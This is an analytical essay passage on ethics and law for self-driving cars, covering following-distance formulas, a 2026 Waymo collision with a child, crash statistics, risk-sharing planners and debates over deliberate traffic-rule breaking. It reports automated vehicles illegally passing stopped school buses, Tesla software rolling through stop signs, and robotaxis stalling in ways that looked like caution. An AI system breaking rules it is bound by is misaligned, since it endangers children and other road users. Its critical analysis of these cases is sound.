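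The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum gap. Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it plausibly can. The car behind takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The gap is safe if the two cars still don't touch:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u is the speed of the front car, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time is a, and its minimum braking rate afterward is b. The front car's maximum braking rate is B. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

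Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), one behind the other, when the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car in front needs 25 metres to stop, so the gap has to be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If the car behind can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 36.75 metres and the gap to 22 metres.

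The choice also determines how many cars a lane can carry. If every car is 5 metres long, travels at 20 metres per second and keeps exactly the minimum gap in metres, the lane carries 3,600 × 20 / (gap + 5) cars per hour.

| Braking assumed for the car behind | Braking assumed for the car in front | Minimum gap | Vehicles per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,667 |
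| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,587 |
| 4 m/s² | stops instantly | 65.4 m | 1,023 |

Lowering the setting from 6 to 4 m/s² reduces the lane's capacity by about 40%. It barely affects the passenger, who arrives 0.9 seconds later because of the extra 18 metres at this speed. The longer gap delays people further back, in a queue the passenger may never see, though on an empty road it delays nobody. In heavy traffic, other drivers will also move into a 40-metre gap, which leaves the car too close to a new vehicle and forces it to drop back again, so the cautious setting may not even produce the intended margin.

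Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. Assuming that the car in front can brake very hard covers more of what could happen, but it makes the autonomous car drive extremely defensively, and if the assumed braking had no limit, traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set these values, which is sensible because the company that chooses the following distance bears few of the consequences for the traffic behind.

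In return, the model comes with a proof that a car following its rules never hits the car in front. When a safe gap becomes unsafe, the car behind still has, by definition, just enough room to respond and brake without contact. It keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes this mathematical guarantee against collisions as the approach's distinguishing feature. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification, the machine-assisted checking of such proofs, to the model. It covers the case of two cars approaching each other in one lane, where both share the responsibility to brake.

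The theorem holds only when its assumptions are true. If the car in front runs into a stopped truck, it will slow much faster than 8 m/s², and the 40-metre gap may be too short. The rule about limited visibility has the same problem. To drive past a row of parked cars, a planner needs an assumption about who might come out from between them and how fast. Assuming that a child could sprint out from behind any of them would make the car crawl down every such street, but the car will eventually hit someone if the planner assumes that nobody will run out.

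### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty. It turned left and drove north at 17 mph, past five vehicles in the opposite lane queuing for a stop sign. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and ran into the road between that vehicle and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo braked, but its front right corner struck her. She reported minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

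The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference matters a great deal to the person being hit, because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed. At 6 mph, the car has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

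The model in the statement is unnamed, but Waymo has published one that would fit. Waymo (2022) described a way of estimating how quickly an attentive driver responds when a crash is imminent. The company calls this imaginary driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". NIEON is a more demanding standard than the average motorist, because the average includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone. In simulations of fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, NIEON would have prevented 62% of the collisions and Waymo's software 75%, according to The Robot Report.

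But the comparison begins at 17 mph, and a careful driver's main advantage may come earlier, in choosing a lower speed beside a line of cars with children climbing out of them. Rough arithmetic suggests how much this mattered. Braking equally hard over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 16. If the Waymo had approached at just under 16 mph and braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped before the point of impact. The hypothetical human driver in Waymo's comparison brakes later, which reduces the square of the speed by only 17² − 14² = 93, and would have stopped in time from a little under 10 mph. This is not a reconstruction, since the girl was also moving and a slower car would have met her at a different point in her run. Still, driving one or two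 miles an hour slower could have prevented the collision.

The delay would have been small. Covering 100 metres takes less than two seconds longer at 15 mph than at 17, and about nine seconds longer at 10 mph. Losing nine seconds on every block with parked cars would make a taxi service very slow, but losing them only outside schools at drop-off time would not, because there are few such places and the risk is concentrated in a few minutes of the day. The same reasoning applies to speed at a hidden crosswalk.

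The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles, opened an inquiry on January 28 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time, the nearby school and the children present. It also asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions, but the answers are blank.

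The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, argues that the car was therefore probably over the limit a moment earlier. That is possible, but the published facts don't establish it, because the car had just turned at a junction and may still have been accelerating as it left the slower zone. Either way, a speed limit that is 15 mph in one spot and 25 mph 40 feet away is a poor guide to how many children are nearby.

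Neither agency has published a conclusion. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still lists the crash as an open case. On November 9, 2026, a Reuters report on a separate school bus inquiry mentioned the NHTSA investigation but gave no outcome (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### Injury crashes per mile

One crash is weak evidence of whether robotaxis in general are too bold. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. According to the company's published data, they were in 0.71 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the estimated 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rate was 0.01 per million miles, 94% lower than the 0.23 for human drivers. These figures include crashes regardless of who caused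 them.

Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers are hard to compare because robotaxi companies have to report even slight contact, while human drivers often don't report crashes. For this comparison, Waymo therefore counts only injury crashes and raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% that are never reported to the police. It also excludes freeways and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

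The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar result with older data. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the institute's researchers reviewed 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged that police would have heard about only 22% of them if a human had been driving. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that police record. The difference in police-recorded crashes ranged by city from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The two analyses are not fully independent, since both rely on crash reports that companies file with the government and on mileage that Waymo supplies. Still, only very large errors in the adjustments could explain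 a gap this size.

Raw crash counts can give the opposite impression. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 by early October, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the fleet was growing throughout, and more than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury. The newspaper also found three fatal robotaxi crashes, including one in Arizona in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three.

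If Waymo miles replace ordinary human driving, these rates imply about three fewer injury crashes per million miles, so parking the fleet would make the streets more dangerous. If the robotaxi miles instead replace bus rides or walks, or come from trips that people would not otherwise have made, they may add as many as 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, as the one in Santa Monica was doing, so each mile a passenger travels takes more than one mile of driving.

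A low average crash rate also doesn't justify any particular driving choice. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers could still pass schools too fast, if slowing down there would prevent injuries and add a few seconds to the trip. And 220 million miles of driving can be enough to show that injuries are rarer, but not that deaths are extremely rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggested that the public would want a fatality rate a thousand times lower than that of human drivers. They wanted a proof because they calculated that confirming this rate by driving would take about 30 billion miles, starting again with every change to the software.

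### Whose safety counts

An average crash rate combines everyone's injuries, so a company could improve it by protecting its passengers much better and cyclists slightly worse. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car must ever accept a small risk to its passengers to spare someone else a larger one.

In Goodall's example, an automated car waits in traffic near a crosswalk while a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 mph. The automated car could escape into the next lane, but the distracted driver might then enter the crosswalk and hit a pedestrian. If the automated car stays, it absorbs the impact, and its passengers have the protection of seat belts and a modern car body. American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so the car would be free to move. A car that minimised total harm would stay even if the crash were going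 to paralyse its passenger, which he expects most people to find unacceptable. Between these positions, the car should stay once the risk to others is high enough relative to the risk to its own passengers, but nobody has specified that ratio.

Goodall also asks whether the answer changes if the car is empty. It surely does, because an empty robotaxi has no occupants to protect, only the vehicle itself, and it can brake as sharply as it can without hurting anyone on board.

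He worries that manufacturers will favour their own customers without outsiders noticing, since a slight bias would be hard to find in complex software. In ordinary traffic, the only sign might be that the car drives a little nearer to bicycles than to trucks. Geisslinger's (2024) Munich doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, starts with the familiar example of a car between a truck and a cyclist. Its planner estimates each person's risk from the probability of a collision and the harm it would do to that person, then chooses among trajectories according to how they distribute risk.

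It does so by four principles. The Bayes principle favours the lowest total risk, and the equality principle the smallest differences between people's risks. The maximin principle favours whoever stands to fare worst. The responsibility principle takes account of who created the danger. Each principle has its own cost and its own weight. Leaving responsibility aside, a simplified version of the formula looks like this:

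risk cost = w₁ × total risk + w₂ × difference between risks + w₃ × largest single risk

Suppose the passenger and the cyclist each face a risk of 3, in arbitrary units, when the car is in the middle of the lane. Moving away from the truck changes the risk to 1 for the passenger and 4 for the cyclist. This lowers the total risk from 6 to 5, so the Bayes principle favours moving over. The equality and maximin principles favour the middle, because moving over raises the difference between the two risks from 0 to 3 and the larger risk from 3 to 4. With all three weights at 1, the weighted sum is 6 + 0 + 3 = 9 in the middle and 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 after moving over, so the car stays in the middle. If the other two weights stay at 1, the car moves over only when the weight on total risk is above 4.

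Equality is a poor principle by itself because a risk of 5 for each person satisfies it as well as a risk of 3 for each, although the lower risk is better for everyone. Responsibility is the most troubling of the four principles on everyday streets. If the planner discounts the risk to whoever caused the danger, it will give less weight to a nine-year-old because she ran into the road. Adults may accept such a rule for one another, but children cannot reasonably be held to it.

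The planner also sets a maximum acceptable risk, which puts a number on the "how much?" raised by the parked-car argument. Geisslinger took the weights from an experiment on people's preferences among the principles, then ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios to compare its effects with those of existing methods. This comparison of modelled risk cannot establish that the estimates of harm are right, or that a principle participants favoured is fair to people who took no part in the experiment.

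Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner assesses every risk from the automated car's own perspective, when the risk can look different to other road users. A car may correctly calculate that it can safely overtake through another driver's blind spot and pull in ahead, but the other driver, who did not see it coming, may be startled into braking or swerving. They also object that the planner does not specify how much progress the car should make.

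Their own planner can minimise any one of three costs. The egoistic cost covers the risk that others pose to the car. The altruistic cost covers the risk that the car poses to others, including their uncertainty about what the car will do next. The collective cost is the average of the two. In each case the planner also tries to follow its route at a target speed. They tested it in 683 simulated scenarios of turning, merging and highway driving.

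Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22% and raised the car's own risk by 7% to 9%. It hardly slowed the car, which on average covered within 2% of the egoistic car's distance in every group of scenarios. At T-junctions, when others were very unsure what the car would do, the purely altruistic version covered 11% less distance than the egoistic one and put the car at considerably more risk, without making others much safer than the collective version did.

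This suggests that consideration for others can require little sacrifice, though the simulation was an easy test. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. The researchers also set the other vehicles' uncertainty about the car by hand, because few good models of it exist yet. Crash severity depended on speeds and angles and did not account for how many people each vehicle carried.

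The planner's caution depended on how well other drivers could predict the car. It sped up and merged into a narrow gap when they could predict the car well, and otherwise slowed down and took a larger gap further back. Tolksdorf and colleagues call the faster merge assertive driving, and they think it is acceptable because other drivers can anticipate it.

Press reports have described real robotaxis becoming more assertive as well, after years of complaints that they were timid. The cars may have learned to take gaps that were always safe, or their makers may have accepted smaller safety margins to save time. An onlooker would see the same quick merge in both cases. Telling them apart would require records of crashes and near misses on the same streets before and after the change, along with some idea of how often other drivers had to brake to make room.

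### When caution creates danger

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that lets a car change lanes only if no other driver has to adjust. The rule sounds careful but works badly, because in dense traffic a large enough gap may never open. If none does, the car stops at the end of its lane and has to join moving traffic from a standstill, which is harder and more dangerous than merging at speed. Drivers behind it may swerve around it while it waits.

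Sudden or unnecessary braking is the more common worry, because the driver behind may not stop in time. Waymo's crash figures offer weak evidence of this. Its cars had only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers, but 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 93% fewer involving pedestrians. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In Los Angeles County, 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

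A more innocent explanation fits these numbers about as well. At human rates, Waymo's mileage would have put 139 vehicles in rear-end injury crashes. Each such crash involves a vehicle that hits and a vehicle that gets hit, so roughly 70 of those vehicles would have been the one in front. Waymo's cars had 73 cases in all. If they almost never run into the back of anyone, then other drivers hit them from behind about as often as they hit human-driven cars. On that reading, cautious driving has not made Waymo's cars more likely to be hit from behind, but it has not protected them from inattentive drivers either. Crash reports that recorded why each Waymo had braked would show which explanation is right.

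The clearest case of harm from stopping came in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action and robotaxis stalled, blocking streets. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, whom Blad interviewed about the school incidents, listed robotaxis' failures during power outages among the earlier problems with the technology. When many cars stop at once because they cannot tell whose turn it is, they block buses, ambulances and one another, even though stopping looks like the safe choice for each car alone. Human drivers also get confused at dark junctions, but they do so separately, and most of them get through. Cars that run the same software are likely to get stuck for the same reason at the same moment.

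Raising the weight on mobility would be risky because it could make a car enter a junction it cannot interpret, just as a badly designed reward function can score a crash above a long wait. California requires drivers to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, and a car that can do this reliably gets its passengers through slowly without endangering anyone. It was physically possible to drive those streets this way, so the stalled cars were mostly a technical failure that looked like caution. Their operators needed software that could recognise a dark signal and proceed in turn, and a way to clear stuck cars from the road when the software failed.

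## Legality: when may a car break a traffic rule

A car at a dead traffic light can proceed lawfully, but a car stuck behind a parked delivery van on a street with a solid centre line may have no lawful way forward. Its planner must either wait for the van's driver to return or cross the line.

Legality, as a design value, means obeying traffic law. It overlaps with safety, since most traffic rules exist to prevent crashes. People also value it because shared rules make a car predictable to other road users and let legislatures, rather than software companies, decide who gives way to whom.

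### Legal, safe and blameless

Obeying the law can be dangerous. *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an Atlantic article, imagines a small branch sticking out over a highway. A human driver steers slightly over the centre line to avoid it, but an automated car that never crosses a double yellow line stops abruptly, and the driver behind runs into it. Driving at the speed limit can also be dangerous. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that Britain's Highway Code describes the limit as an absolute maximum that is not safe in all conditions.

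A car can also break the law without making anyone less safe, for example by stopping 13 inches from the kerb instead of 11. A Florida court found that stopping more than 12 inches away was enough to justify a traffic stop, according to *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022).

Liability, meaning who has to answer for what happened, is also a separate question. A driver can break a rule without being charged, or obey every specific rule and still lose a lawsuit for carelessness. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while an injured person suing for compensation usually has to show only that carelessness was more likely than not. Even the car that stopped for the branch might be blamed. Florida presumes that the rear driver in a rear-end crash was negligent, but an unexpected stop by the car in front can rebut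 that presumption.

A planner that minimised its maker's liability would therefore behave differently from one that minimised violations, and neither would necessarily hurt the fewest people.

### Four answers

Some people think an automated car should never break certain traffic rules. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which recommends legal reforms, received 178 responses to its first consultation on automated vehicles, and Reed and colleagues examined the published answers about speeding and driving onto the pavement. Opponents of any speeding argued that limits reflect the physics of stopping and of surviving a crash, that any tolerance would become the new limit, and that a car should not start a manoeuvre that it can only finish safely by speeding.

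In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton took a much looser view. They wanted a firm rule against collisions but suggested treating traffic laws as costs, which a planner weighs against safety, traffic flow and travel time. A car could then cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked vehicle, as city drivers do. They noted that Google had already programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where this increased safety.

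Gerdes has since moved to a stricter position. Ford has a corporate policy to "always follow the law", Gerdes explained in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), and wanted to know whether the policy applied to automated driving. Gerdes and collaborators at Ford concluded that a car should break a traffic rule only when it has to in order to avoid a collision. Their paper, the one by D'Amato and colleagues, sets four conditions:

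- A collision is imminent.
- No lawful manoeuvre would avoid it.
- Obeying the rule would do more harm than breaking it.
- The manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care that the car owes to anyone else.

Otherwise the car obeys every explicit rule. Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may interpret it in favour of mobility, as long as the risk is reasonable. For instance, if the traffic code lets drivers cross the centre line to avoid an "obstruction", the car may treat a double-parked van as one.

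To make this programmable, D'Amato and colleagues define three nested boundaries around the car. The outermost is the ride comfort boundary, within which other road users may force the car to brake or steer in ways its passengers find unpleasant. The duty-of-care boundary marks the smallest distance that satisfies that duty, and it varies with speed, weather and the kind of road user. The collision boundary lies at or just beyond the bodywork, to allow for sensor error. The car may break a traffic rule only if it predicts a breach of the collision boundary; a breach of the duty-of-care boundary is not enough. It must also expect to be driving legally again, or to have stopped safely, by the end of the manoeuvre.

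Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop in time. If the other lane is empty, the car swerves across the line. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

That result is easy to accept if swerving would cause a head-on crash, but harder if the oncoming driver would only have to brake sharply. The fourth condition forbids bringing a third person inside the duty-of-care boundary, which is a safety margin, even if no collision would follow. The car could therefore hit a pedestrian rather than frighten another driver. D'Amato and colleagues recognize part of the problem and warn that an overly large margin can remove options for avoiding a crash. A smaller margin would make such cases rarer but would not eliminate them. A better rule would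 let the car enter someone's margin when it can confidently predict that they will be unhurt.

Reed and colleagues would allow more violations if they reduced the overall risk on the road. For example, a car might briefly exceed the speed limit to finish overtaking before it meets oncoming traffic. They doubt that anyone could list all such exceptions in advance, so they want governments to adopt an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores possible actions by how well they serve values the public has agreed on, with road safety first. The car would break a rule when doing so scored higher than obeying it. In practice, this is a cost function whose weights are set by elected representatives after public consultation, rather than by a manufacturer.

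Iagnemma, then president of the car-parts maker Aptiv's self-driving division, argued in *Reaching Safety at Scale May Involve Some "Rule Breaking"* that a car should look for the safest action even if it violates the rules of the road. The guidelines that Suryana and colleagues drew from their expert interviews also allow exceptions for comfort and efficiency if safety does not suffer.

The four positions give different instructions in ordinary cases.

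| | Pedestrian steps out, other lane empty | Van blocks the lane, solid line, clear view | Traffic is moving 5 mph over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | Brake in lane | Wait | Keep to the limit |
| Law as one cost among others (Gerdes and Thornton) | Cross the line | Cross the line | Possibly keep up |
| Only to avoid a collision (D'Amato and colleagues) | Cross the line | Wait, unless the code excepts obstructions | Keep to the limit |
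| Where road safety gains (Reed and colleagues) | Cross the line | Wait, unless waiting is more dangerous | Keep up only if that is safer |

Only the strictest position requires the car to stay in its lane when a pedestrian steps out, and few people would defend it in that case. The serious disagreement is about the cases in the other two columns, where nobody is about to get hurt.

The road-safety test is attractive in principle, but the car has to apply it using its own estimates. If the software puts the risk of injury at two in a million for waiting behind the van and one in a million for crossing the line, the car crosses. But if the software has overlooked how often the van hides a motorcycle, the true risk of crossing might be three in a million, and waiting would have been safer. Such errors don't cancel out over many trips, because a car that breaks rules whenever its estimates favour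 doing so will break them most often in situations where it has underestimated the danger. A legislature that adopts this test should therefore require a large predicted gain in safety before a car may break a rule.

### The argument from human practice

The case for treating traffic law as a cost rests largely on how people already drive. Gerdes and Thornton's reasoning runs roughly as follows.

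1. Human drivers treat traffic laws as flexible and weigh them against speed, convenience and safety.
2. Traffic as people know it depends on this flexibility.
3. An automated car that shares the road with people should drive in a way that fits in with them.
4. So its planner should weigh traffic laws against other goals instead of treating them as fixed limits.

Drivers often break traffic rules. They roll through stop signs, speed by a few miles per hour, and use the shoulder to pass a car waiting to turn left. But some of what looks like rule-breaking is legal. The Uniform Vehicle Code, the model for American state traffic laws, requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practicable". A Texas court held that a driver commits no offence by leaving the lane to some degree, where prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. People also bend some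 rules much more readily than others. A driver who habitually does 35 in a 30 zone may never have run a red light on purpose, so the habit is at most an argument for flexibility about speed.

Gerdes and Thornton describe drivers as choosing a speed that balances a quicker trip against the likelihood and cost of a ticket. On a three-mile trip, driving at 35 mph instead of 30 saves about 50 seconds. If a ticket costs $200 and the driver gets one every 2,000 trips, the expected cost is 10 cents per trip. Someone who would pay more than 10 cents to arrive 50 seconds sooner will speed. This calculation leaves out the danger to pedestrians, so a planner that copied it would be more willing to speed where police enforce the limit less, even though the limit exists to protect people on the road.

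The second premise is true of some rules and exaggerated for others. Google's early cars got stuck at four-way stops because they waited for everyone else to stop completely, which people rarely did. A car can solve this problem by stopping and then edging forward to show that it intends to go, which breaks no rule. A blocked lane is harder, because traffic will come to a standstill if no car goes around the van blocking it. Speeding is the weakest example, because a car doing 30 in a 30 zone may annoy the drivers behind it but doesn't prevent them from reaching their destinations.

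Driving like the surrounding traffic may also be safer. Some respondents to the Law Commission wanted automated cars to match the speed of nearby traffic, because frustrated drivers overtake dangerously. Reed and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Goodall that found automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind, probably because of when and where they stopped at junctions. Waymo's more recent injury-crash figures show no clear excess of rear-end strikes, so cars can apparently become more predictable without breaking more traffic rules.

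The third premise is the most doubtful. People forgive one another's small violations partly because humans have limited attention and imprecise control. Opponents of speeding told the Law Commission that tolerances above the limit are a legacy of inaccurate speedometers, short lapses of attention and older enforcement equipment. An automated car measures its speed continuously, so these reasons don't justify giving it the same tolerance.

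A violation written into software is also more deliberate and widespread than a driver's lapse. A driver who misjudges a yellow light makes one mistake, regrets it and perhaps takes more care next time. An engineer who permits a car to run late yellows makes that decision in advance for thousands of cars, and the company earns money from the faster trips. The car also records each violation, so police and courts would have to decide whether to prosecute offences that no officer saw. Gerdes and Thornton themselves found the idea of a robot programmed to bend the law systematically "somewhat unsettling".

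Planning ahead, though, gives engineers time to consult lawyers, test the manoeuvre in simulation and publish the conditions for it, none of which a hurried driver can do. The problem is planning such violations privately. A company that announced exactly when its cars would cross a solid line, and gave officials a chance to object, would be acting more responsibly than most motorists.

D'Amato and colleagues add a democratic argument for obedience. If automated cars reliably follow the traffic code, a city that lowers a speed limit can expect them to slow down the same day, which it can't expect of human drivers. D'Amato and colleagues want developers who think a rule slows everyone down without improving safety to take it up with regulators. They accept that strict obedience will reduce mobility somewhat in the meantime.

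Strict obedience could have a large downside where officials wrote a rule expecting people to bend it. A council may set a low speed limit because it knows that drivers will exceed it, or paint a solid line along a street where delivery vans stop all day. If every car obeyed such rules, it would become clear that they were badly written. Rewriting them takes time, but it gives everyone on the street a say, including people who never ride in a robotaxi. The way people drive is good evidence of which rules need attention, but it does not entitle a company to decide privately which ones to ignore.

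### What the law now allows

American law already excuses some violations through the defence of necessity. A defendant who relies on it admits breaking the rule but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. In some states, such as Texas, the defence is part of the criminal code, and in others it comes from court decisions. Florida's standard instructions to juries, which D'Amato and colleagues reproduce, require all of the following:

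- The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger or emergency, and had not intentionally caused it.
- The danger threatened significant harm to the defendant or someone else.
- The harm was real and imminent.
- The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law.
- The defendant broke the law out of necessity, to avoid the danger.
- The harm avoided outweighed the harm caused.

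In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Being late for a meeting or bored behind a slow cyclist falls far short of this standard.

The defence is hard to apply to a programmed car because it assumes a person who believed, at that moment, that someone was in danger. The engineer who wrote the rule for swerving faced no danger and may have written it years earlier. Courts could treat the software's prediction as the relevant belief, or ask whether the engineers' general policy was reasonable, and the two approaches could produce different verdicts. D'Amato and colleagues sensibly argue that the car should avoid injuring someone even if it caused the emergency and would lose the defence. But they are too optimistic in claiming that existing law makes new legislation unnecessary,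 because by their own account few traffic cases reach an appeals court, and a decision in one state does not bind another.

California's rules for traffic citations were written for human drivers, so police who stopped an empty robotaxi had nobody to cite. A state law passed in 2024 lets officers issue the manufacturer with a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" from July 2026, but it does not make any new manoeuvre legal. The manufacturer has to report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which grants and can suspend the permits that driverless cars need.

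Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, covers the case of the blocked lane. It requires an autonomous vehicle to be able to follow the traffic rules by itself. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking them, it must put itself in a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping somewhere safe. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who need not be in the car and who decides whether to approve it. The decision about the van is therefore left to a person, which causes a delay and relies on that person's judgement from a distance. The Act also gives priority to protecting human life in an unavoidable accident.

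British law relies more on a general standard. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a "competent and careful driver", and dangerous if it falls far below. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must similarly aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also requires a self-driving car to travel legally, which it defines as travelling with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. Parliament evidently did not expect perfect obedience, but accepting a low risk of infractions is different from permitting a car to break a rule on purpose.

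The 1988 Act makes specific exceptions. Driving on the pavement is normally an offence, but not if the driver can prove that it was to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. The Law Commission asked whether automated cars should also be able to drive on the pavement in some situations. Most respondents accepted it as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. Like the statute's exceptions, the responses favoured safety over mobility.

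### Speeding as a setting

Even the respondents who could imagine an automated car speeding did not think it should do so simply because an occupant asked. Tesla allows something close to that with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human watches and remains legally responsible. Drivers have been able to influence how far the system exceeds the speed limit, first by setting a margin and later by choosing a driving profile.

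US regulators' response has varied with the violation. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove a feature that let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph when the software detected nobody nearby. A year later, it recalled about 363,000 cars over several faults, including how the software responded to changes in speed limits. In October 2025, Tesla released a faster driving profile called "Mad Max", and drivers reported that their cars went well over the speed limit. NHTSA asked Tesla for information and said that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. That month, NHTSA also opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road.

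It is hard to find a principle that forbids the rolling stop but lets the driver choose to speed. Rolling through an empty junction at walking pace is probably less dangerous than doing 15 mph over the limit in traffic. The difference may be that the software broke the stop-sign rule by default, while a driver who picks a fast profile has made a decision and can get a ticket for it. But the company still designed the profile and wrote the software that carries it out. Reed and colleagues reject a related proposal, a knob that lets passengers choose whose safety the car puts first, partly because it places so much responsibility on the user. Their objection applies here too. The pedestrian whom a speeding Tesla endangers had no part in choosing the profile, and a robotaxi would have no driver to blame.

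### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

One of the clearest American traffic rules is that drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. All 50 states have this rule. It deliberately makes no exception for when no child is visible, because a child may be about to come out from in front of the bus.

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. According to a letter from NHTSA, the car came out of a side street on the bus's right. It turned left across the front of the bus, passing close to children getting off, and then went past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

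NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such cases by late November. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Atlanta's public schools counted six cases.

Waymo installed new software on its cars between November 5 and 17 and said they now handled these situations better than human drivers. But the Austin district told NHTSA that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo said it had made updates to fix the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On November 20, the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district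 spokesperson told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By December 1, Waymo had received 20 citations in the district since the start of the school year.

Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars on December 10. The cars already had the new software, so the recall mainly put the defect and its remedy on the public record.

The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin on January 12, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., an empty oncoming Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human-driven car passed before the assistant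 answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car. Two days later, a similar incident involved a bus on a special-needs route.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the earlier recall had fixed the defect. The Straits Times reported that the query covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

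### Why the cars drove on

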